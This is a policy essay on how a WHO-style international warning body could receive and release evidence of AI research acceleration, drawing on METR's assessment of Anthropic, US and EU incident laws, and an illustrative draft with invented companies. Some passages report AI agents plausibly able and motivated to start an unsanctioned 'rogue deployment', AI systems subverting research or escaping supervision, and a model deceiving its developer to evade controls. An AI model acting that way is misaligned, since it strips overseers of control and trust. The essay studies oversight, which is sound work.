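METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic now works at twice its old speed, but without AI's contribution it would work at about 1.2 times its old speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

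Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and could freely publish its main conclusions and a table describing which evidence it could and could not discuss.

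Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and even with full access, researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. A warning body with the same data would probably also have had to report a wide range.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public document can omit details that are in the confidential version. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read both versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version also described an overall speed-up of more than two as plausible.

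METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it made a close call sound reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

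Without METR, outsiders would not have known that the two versions differed. This is probably the best argument so far for letting an independent organisation read confidential evidence even when it can publish very little of it. METR's conclusions also lost some detail before reaching the public. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

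### Which evidence needs confidentiality

Some of the evidence needs little protection. Companies already publish benchmark results, though Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect them to advertise strong results and leave out weak ones. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four more sensitive metrics:

- AI's role in high-stakes research decisions,
- incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research,
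- how companies distribute their computing power, and
- computing's share of research spending.

Governments could publish these as industry-wide figures, which would protect each company's secrets but could hide the most important change. If one of five equally sized companies doubled its research speed and the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20%. The body holding the data would therefore have to see each company's figures, even if it published only the average.

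Companies have so far shared more with METR than with any other outsider. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published earlier in 2026, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one conclusion of that report, that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. METR published this uncomfortable finding while holding sensitive information from four competitors.

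The arrangement is voluntary, however, and a company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse to cooperate next time. Each company may also hesitate to develop or share measures of automation unless its rivals do the same, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The report recommends that companies agree on standard measures now, in formats they could share later, possibly with a government's help. It also warns that annual assessments would be too slow if AI develops quickly.

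Permanent access would help with both problems. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to monitor its metrics and report incidents. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require something similar of the most advanced companies. They compare it with the American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, and with federal supervision of banks. Inspectors who stay on site can notice changes between reports, and the company does not choose when they inspect.

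### What governments receive

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It also requires the largest developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could cover risks from automated research, but the law does not require them to include specific indicators, such as AI's share of research work. Chan and colleagues see similar gaps in New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

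Most reporting duties in these laws also begin only after some harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that under SB 53 even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The only trigger they found in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act that doesn't require confirmed harm is SB 53's provision for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A sudden doubling of research speed injures nobody, so a company could choose not to report it without breaking an incident-reporting rule.

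The EU's code of practice applies the AI Act's rules on systemic risk to companies that sign it. It names four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Fast automated research could contribute to any of them, but the code does not list the speed of research as a separate area.

The American arrangement covers models, not research. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials can learn what a finished model does by testing it, but not how quickly the company is working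 on the next one.

### Whether any international body receives it

No treaty obliges companies or governments to give AI acceleration evidence to an international body. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI was set up in 2025 to assess existing research and cannot demand a company's data. The network of national AI institutes is voluntary, so its members can share only what they have obtained at home and are free to pass on. METR has informal links to several governments. It says it is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Those links do not entitle any government to the evidence METR holds in confidence.

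Britain has proposed a first step towards an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

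Disclosure of risks could include evidence of acceleration, and independent checks could include visits like METR's. But a set of principles alone would not give anyone a right to a company's figures. The negotiators would still have to decide who receives the figures, how often, and what the recipient may pass on.

### A test of emergency rules for AI

Gomez and colleagues have gone further than most in turning emergency rules from other fields into a working procedure for AI. Their framework puts eight criteria to an incident in order:

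1. **Causation:** did AI help to cause it?
2. **Scope:** do existing laws exclude it, as some do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did AI help somebody towards a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern:** does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-point scale)?
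6. **Spread:** does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Each incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means it needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means it needs no international response.

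The third criterion is based directly on the list of diseases that governments must always report to WHO, and it triggers escalation before anybody has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. They also ignore intent, as the health rules do. The grouping of related incidents comes from European financial regulation, and the near-miss rule has precedents in aviation and banking.

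The researchers then worked through ten real incidents, asking which criterion would have applied and what evidence was available at the time.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by state-sponsored hackers using Anthropic's Claude | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed user database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
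| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Public attack by an AI agent on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Reported use of AI by Israel's military to select targets | Discard |
| Alleged failure by OpenAI to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
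| Russian disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents such as the espionage campaign, which triggered immediate escalation. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, so the case escalated only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess the images together.

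Their account of that result is not entirely consistent. They report that the images and the psychological harm both escalated on severity, which requires level 4, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding categories together. The two escalations therefore seem to rest partly on the researchers' judgement that the harm was obviously serious.

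Unlike Edelstein and colleagues' test of WHO's decision instrument, this test had no independent answers to check its results against. The people who designed the framework chose the incidents, applied the criteria and decided whether the outcomes were right. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different conclusions. The exercise is good evidence of where such rules run into trouble, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed.

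The most important difficulty is what the researchers call standing conditions, meaning harms that continue at a low level across a large population. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harms have no start date, end date or single incident to report. Because they are always present and always international, a rule written for events would either stay triggered permanently or never be triggered. The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the researchers' own framework all share this weakness.

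One proposed solution comes from finance. A bank expects some fraud every month, so it sets a tolerance and raises the alarm when losses exceed it. AI companies would have to agree on definitions and then measure continuously before they could set tolerances. OpenAI and Anthropic publish occasional snapshots of overlapping but different problems, and nobody can combine them.

None of the ten incidents involved a speed-up in AI research, and the list for immediate escalation does not mention one. Acceleration looks much more like a standing condition than an outbreak. AI systems' share of Anthropic's research rose over several months, with no obvious day to report it. An alarm set at a certain tolerance would suit it better, for example one that goes off when a company's models improve at 1.5 times their earlier rate.

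METR's work shows how hard that alarm would be to operate. METR had eleven weeks and extensive private data, but its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. With a tolerance of 1.5, the choice of method could decide whether the alarm sounded. The companies and the body receiving their data would have to agree on the method before any of them knew what result it would give.

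## Which of the health rules would work for AI acceleration evidence?

A warning body could copy some of the health rules almost unchanged, including contact points that can be reached at all hours, formal requests with a deadline, and a power to warn governments that no single government can veto. A duty to report could also work if it applied to companies and covered trends as well as sudden events. Confidentiality would be harder to design, because a government could use a warning to race its rivals instead of protecting its people. The advice that comes with a health emergency would transfer least well, because governments have not agreed what to do if AI research suddenly speeds up.

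### The duty to report

Outbreak evidence starts in clinics, and a government can usually order them to hand it over. Evidence of AI acceleration starts in a few companies, whose governments may have no right to see it. A reporting duty that covered only governments would therefore achieve little. Companies would have to report to a national office, which would forward the reports to the warning body.

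A warning body could cover most of the leading AI research by questioning a handful of companies, whereas WHO has to rely on health workers in nearly 200 countries to recognise something strange. But a company has more reason to keep quiet than a doctor does. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are almost the only people who can see most AI hazards early, and that they have the least incentive to report them, so they conclude that reporting should be compulsory.

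The reporting procedures would be easy to copy. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes contact points at both AI companies and the responsible government agency, with 24-hour emergency phone lines like those American nuclear operators already have. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines by severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar clause for acceleration reports would have little downside and would give company lawyers one less reason to delay.

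Deadlines like these suit sudden events better than trends. If AI systems did 22% of a company's research one month and 26% the next, an official who asked each month whether the new figure was unexpected might keep answering "no" until the research was fully automated.

The tolerances that Gomez and colleagues suggest for other slow-moving harms would also help with AI acceleration. Each company would report its figures every month, and would report again within days if any figure crossed its tolerance.

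WHO has declared emergencies over polio and mpox without a clear starting date for either, which suggests that its rules can handle trends. Epidemiologists can count polio cases in much the same way everywhere, but AI companies have no common unit for measuring acceleration. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether its newest model could automate research, most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Agreeing on what to measure could easily take longer than drafting a requirement to report it.

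### Reports from other sources

Outbreaks are hard to hide because people talk about them, and other disasters leave traces too. Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. A company that doubles the speed of its research leaves no comparable trace.

Outsiders can still monitor data centres and researchers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. He also thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because so few people can advance the frontier. Outsiders might learn from these signs that a large programme existed, but little about how fast it was progressing. An intelligence explosion driven by better software could run on computers a company already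 owned, with fewer researchers than before.

Released models are more informative about speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found clear acceleration in several public measures, apparently beginning with the "reasoning" models of 2024. The acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. The British policy institute Chatham House suggests third parties could look for unusual patterns in how public AI systems behave, much as financial regulators watch markets before they inspect a firm.

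Outsiders can study some of the evidence, but only what companies release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

An employee who contacted the warning body would be the nearest equivalent to a doctor who contacts WHO. The body would depend more on such people than WHO does and would have fewer other leads, so it should protect their identities by default, which the health rules do not do.

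The best reply to these objections is that an AI warning body would need rumours less than WHO does. It could ask every leading AI company the same questions each month, or keep inspectors at each one, which WHO could never do at every hospital.

That works only where governments allow it. Barnett expects that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres would also refuse access to secret AI research. Their refusal would cause trouble even if no secret programme existed, because rivals would still want proof that there wasn't one.

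### Confidentiality between rivals

A report of Ebola in a neighboring country helps a government protect its people and gives it no reason to want an outbreak of its own, but a report of a breakthrough in automated research may well make a government want the same breakthrough. Even without technical detail, such a warning could add to the danger by leading rivals to spend more, skip safety tests or, as Chan and colleagues fear, threaten whoever is ahead.

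Such news can change expectations within days. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on 5 November 2026. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of such systems arriving before 2029 at 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), wrote that the estimate had moved many other people's expectations in the same direction.

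None of this shows that a rival company sped up, but one number with a wide margin of error changed informed people's expectations within a week, and a company's plans presumably depend on its expectations.

The leading companies already announce much of their progress. OpenAI argues that people need to know how AI systems are driving research inside companies to have a meaningful say in how the technology develops. While companies keep publishing, a warning body that repeated their announcements would do little to intensify the race. Revealing a leap that a company had kept secret could intensify it much more, but other governments would also most want to know about such a leap.

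A country leading in AI has less to gain from reporting than a country with an outbreak. Congo got foreign help within days of the Ebola declaration, and could not have hidden the deaths for long. A state whose companies were pulling ahead in AI would need no such help, might be able to hide their progress for months, and would lose part of its lead by disclosing it. A promise of confidentiality would reduce that state's losses from reporting, but would not make reporting worthwhile.

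But silence is also risky for the leader. Rivals who know nothing may assume the worst, so a state whose research has doubled in speed could face threats meant for one with a tenfold speedup. A trusted body could calm these fears by reporting the true speedup, at least while it was modest. The leader also can't be certain it is ahead unless others report too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state can show it wants to avoid a race by sharing some of what it knows. It cites a Cold War precedent involving the Soviet Union and locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The argument is stronger for safeguards than for evidence of speed, because everyone is safer when a rival copies a lock but not when it copies a faster way of doing research.

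The existing release conditions would need rewriting. WHO may share a confidential report once a disease has crossed a border, but AI companies sell their products in many countries from the first day, so a similar condition would always be met. The condition that a country lacks the capacity to contain a disease would adapt better, with evidence that a company could not control its own systems as the AI equivalent.

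### The committee and the decision-maker

WHO can find independent experts on most diseases in universities and health ministries, but many of the people who know most about automated AI research work for the companies doing it. WHO had a milder version of this problem in 2009, when it kept the names of its swine flu committee members secret, which, as Heath recounts, raised legitimate concerns about ties to drug companies. Publishing members' names and interests would help an AI warning body, but it would not supply more independent experts.

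Members would also have to read companies' secrets. An American expert and a Chinese expert on the same committee would each learn about the other country's companies, and their governments would know that they had. To avoid this, the body's permanent staff could review each company's figures and give the committee only a combined assessment. WHO's committees already work partly like this, since the Director-General chooses what evidence to put before them. But a committee that saw only the combined assessment would have trouble noticing if the staff had misread the figures.

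Letting one official declare an emergency is worth copying because it is fast. In May 2026 the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency two days before the committee met. A body that needed every government's agreement could not have done that, and it would also have given a leading state a veto. But governments might not trust one official with a warning that could affect share prices and military plans, especially when the evidence is partly a forecast.

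Governments tolerate the Director-General's power largely because a declaration forces nobody to do anything, and they might accept a warning about AI acceleration on the same terms. But having the legal power to warn doesn't ensure that someone will use it promptly. In January 2020, the Director-General could have declared an emergency over COVID-19 when the committee split, but he waited another week.

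### Levels of alert

Several levels of alert would suit a gradual speed-up better than a single alarm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows six phases from epidemiology and pairs them with measures ranging from early monitoring to compulsory audits. A type of incident can move back to a worse phase if a safeguard stops working. The scheme covers recurring AI incidents, not the speed of research, but a warning body could use the same idea.

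WHO's experience in 2009 is a reason for caution. Its influenza plan had six phases, each with recommended measures such as stockpiling vaccine or screening travellers. Heath explains that WHO wrote the plan expecting a deadly bird flu, whereas swine flu spread widely but was mostly mild. WHO kept raising the phase anyway, then quietly deleted references to severity from its materials instead of admitting that the plan did not fit.

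The phases measured how far a virus had spread, but many of the recommended measures made sense only for a severe virus. A scale based purely on the speed of AI research could have the same flaw. A slower company that lost track of what its systems were doing could be more dangerous than one that doubled its speed but still supervised its systems well. A warning body would need separate scales for speed and for control, and should avoid tying fixed measures to either.

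### Advice without an agreed response

A health minister who hears of an emergency knows roughly what to do (look for cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts), but no minister has a similar list for an intelligence explosion. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* notes that no international body is responsible for coordinating a response to AI incidents, and that countries have no standard way of reporting them to one another. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Governments would have to create that option before a warning body could recommend using it.

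Under the system Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit ineffective, and let other states check their compliance. They could hardly negotiate such a system in the weeks after a warning.

Waiting could also permanently close off options. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on just a few, and once it exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks nobody may be able to tell when governments have passed the point of no return, so he recommends acting early. If a warning body waited for strong evidence, its best advice might be out of date.

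The 2026 Ebola declaration was useful even though no approved vaccine or treatment existed for that strain, because hospitals could still isolate patients. The closest AI equivalent might be moving automated research onto isolated networks, which Chan and colleagues suggest. A warning body could also advise governments to question their own companies, tighten security and rehearse their emergency plans. All of that is feasible now, but none of it would stop an intelligence explosion.

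Governments could prepare stronger measures in advance. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, citing HFCs, a group of gases covered by the ozone treaty. Full draft rules for phasing them down were ready years before governments reached agreement in Kigali in 2016. Chatham House also recommends direct lines between leaders and "red lines" that would trigger particular measures if crossed. A warning would be more useful if draft agreements already existed, though an amendment on gases is a modest precedent for restraining a technology as valuable as AI.

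### What a delay costs

AI progress is currently much slower than the spread of an epidemic in its first weeks. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or 110 days, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/110) over a delay of *t* days. The table compares this growth with two outbreaks and with AI progress at ten times today's pace.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in 8 days | Growth in 60 days |
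|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 infections, January 2020 | About 4 days | About fourfold | Early growth did not last |
| Confirmed Ebola cases in Congo, late August to mid-November 2026 | 83 days | 7% | 65% |
| AI task length at today's pace | 110 days | 5% | 46% |
| AI task length at ten times today's pace | 11 days | 66% | About 44-fold |

A delay of eight days, the time WHO lost in January 2020, would put a warning body's figures about 5% out of date today, which is far less than the error in its measurements. The body could reasonably take a week or two to check a surprising report, but a two-month delay would be harder to excuse.

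These percentages measure what AI systems can do, not the harm they cause, so they are not directly equivalent to infections. The growth rate may also be too high for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated task lengths with internal records from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the percentages in the table would not change, because they depend only on the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, AI capabilities would grow less during a delay than the table suggests.

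An intelligence explosion would change the comparison. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation, a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks. An assessment that took eleven weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, would then lag the company by more than two years of progress at today's rate.

The pace of progress would not jump tenfold overnight, so a body that received monthly figures should see it rising. But deadlines that were sensible at the start would become far too long. One remedy is to shorten every deadline in proportion to the measured pace, so that a 14-day deadline today would become seven days at twice today's pace and about 34 hours at ten times.

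### Illustrative release conditions

This draft is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. "AI-led research" here means research that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Leading companies would report their figures monthly to a national office and the warning body, using common definitions. The warning body could share information confidentially with other governments if any of four conditions applied.

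| Condition | Threshold | What other governments learn |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A company improves its models at more than 1.5 times its earlier rate, by at least two of three agreed methods | The range of estimates, without the company's name |
| Breadth | AI-led research rises by at least 10 percentage points within six months at two companies | The size of the rise, without names |
| Control | AI systems subvert research or escape supervision in a way that could happen elsewhere | The weakness and any known remedy |
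| Refusal | A company does not answer a formal request within 14 days | The company's name and what is missing |

Five further rules would apply:

- **Consultation:** the body consults the companies and their governments for up to 14 days before releasing anything, but they have no veto.
- **Exchange:** a government sees figures from foreign companies only if its own companies report. Every government hears about failures of control.
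- **The public:** the body may issue a public warning if the speed or control condition applies at two companies, even if nothing about it is public yet.
- **Trade secrets:** the body never releases research methods, code or detailed computing budgets.
- **Deadlines:** all time limits shorten as AI progress speeds up.

The speed condition requires two methods to agree because METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much between methods. The rule on public warnings is deliberately looser than WHO's.

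### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies lead the field. Alder and Birch operate in one country and Cedar in a rival country, and both countries have joined the system. Alder reports confidentially that AI-led research rose from 1% to 26% in six months, about the same rise as Anthropic published in 2026.

| Day | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder reports the rise | The warning body and Alder's government see the figures |
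| 20 | Birch reports the same rise; the body sends Cedar a formal request | The body and the same government see Birch's figures too |
| 34 | Consultation ends and Cedar has not answered | Governments whose companies report learn of a rise at two unnamed companies; all governments learn that Cedar refused |
| After day 34 | The body considers a public warning | The public learns nothing, because neither the speed nor the control condition applies |

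On day 0, the body's staff would ask Alder how it had counted. In a July note discussing Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed several ways figures on AI output could mislead. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and much of it may be low-value code that nobody would have bothered to write before. The note's guess was that a company's overall research would double in speed only when its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. A share of 26% might therefore correspond to a modest speed-up.

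Even accurate figures would support very different forecasts. AI systems would lead all of Alder's research in about 18 months if the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, but in about eleven weeks if it kept multiplying at the same rate. Hard tasks would probably slow the rise well before the share reached 100%, but the two figures are not enough to predict when.

Birch's report makes a simple mistake less likely, unless both companies used similar AI models to rate their work and those models made the same error. It also meets the breadth condition, so the body begins consulting. By day 34, the length of tasks AI can complete has grown by about 24% at today's pace. At ten times that pace, it would have grown more than eightfold. There would be less growth before the consultation if the companies also reported more often and the deadlines shortened as planned.

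Only three companies lead the field, so once the body names Cedar as the one that refused, every government can identify the other two, and they lose their promised anonymity. The body could withhold Cedar's name, but then governments would not know which company's evidence was missing. With so few companies, the body probably cannot name those that refuse without also identifying those that report.

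Cedar's silence is also hard to interpret, because the company may be far ahead, far behind, or unwilling to help foreign competitors. Alder's government may plan for the worst and urge its companies to hurry. Cedar's government has received no figures, but it can guess why the body suddenly wanted an answer. Alder and Birch may reasonably ask why they should keep reporting if Cedar's only penalty is an embarrassing notice.

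WHO can't punish governments for staying silent either. In the draft's favor, an honest notice about missing information is better than WHO's public praise for China's openness in January 2020, but nobody would learn from the notice how fast Cedar was moving. If Cedar's government had never joined the system, the body would not even have had the right to ask for that information.

The rule on public warnings also fails, because under it the body would tell the public nothing about a rise that a real company chose to publish. If Alder published its own figures, the body could not confirm them, whereas WHO may publish its own account once an outbreak is public. The draft needs a rule that lets the body comment on anything a company has already announced.

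### Heath's three principles

Heath drew three principles for emergency decisions from WHO's handling of swine flu and Ebola, and thought they could apply to other organisations. The draft has further problems when judged by these principles.

**Managed decentralization** means leaving the response to national governments and informal networks where possible, while giving an international body an early role in debating whether that is enough. The draft partly does this, because companies report through national offices and a single company's figures normally stay in its home country. But the draft has no forum for debate before day 34. Heath would set up the expert committee before anybody knew whether there was an emergency. In the invented case, the committee could have met on day 20, when Birch's report arrived.

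Heath's test for taking a problem to the international level is whether it has overwhelmed national governments and the networks that help them. This test suits Ebola better than AI, because Alder's government might be able to restrain Alder but prefer not to, since it benefits from Alder's lead. A warning body would have to consider whether governments were willing to act as well as able. A government might also respond to news about AI by speeding up its own development, whereas national responses to an outbreak usually help neighbouring countries too.

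**Epistemic openness** means that the people deciding should understand all the main consequences of the decision, not only the science. The draft does badly on this because its conditions concern measurements. AI specialists would therefore dominate, although a warning could affect jobs, financial markets and the risk of war. Heath suggests choosing a broader range of experts and making their appointments provisional, so that the public can comment before they become final.

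Every extra member would increase the risk of a company's secrets leaking. A technical panel could examine the figures and pass its conclusions, with the uncertainties, to a broader committee that advised on release. Some people proposed a similar division for WHO after swine flu, but Heath thought it could double the number of meetings and create conflicts of authority. He also warned that the group with the best access to technical knowledge can end up dominating. For AI, that would be the technical panel, whose members might well have come from the companies.

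**Forced dissent** would be the easiest principle to add. Heath suggests that every expert write a short statement before each meeting, saying what they would do and why, and perhaps what evidence would change their mind. During the swine flu emergency, WHO instead circulated the Director-General's draft statement while the committee was meeting, which made disagreement awkward.

In the invented case, one member might write that a rising share of AI-led research did not justify a warning until two methods also showed faster progress. Another might think Cedar's refusal was enough to justify one. If the speed figures arrived a month later, the body would already know which members had said such figures would change their advice. It could publish the statements later with the companies' details removed, though rivals might search them for clues about which company was ahead.

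Heath's account of swine flu also counts against the draft's precise thresholds. He argues that experts bend rigid rules when the facts do not fit, and lose credibility when people notice. A better draft would let the head of the body release a warning when the thresholds have not been met, or hold one back when they have, and require published reasons each time. This would make the body more adaptable, but companies would find it harder to predict what would happen to the figures they send in.
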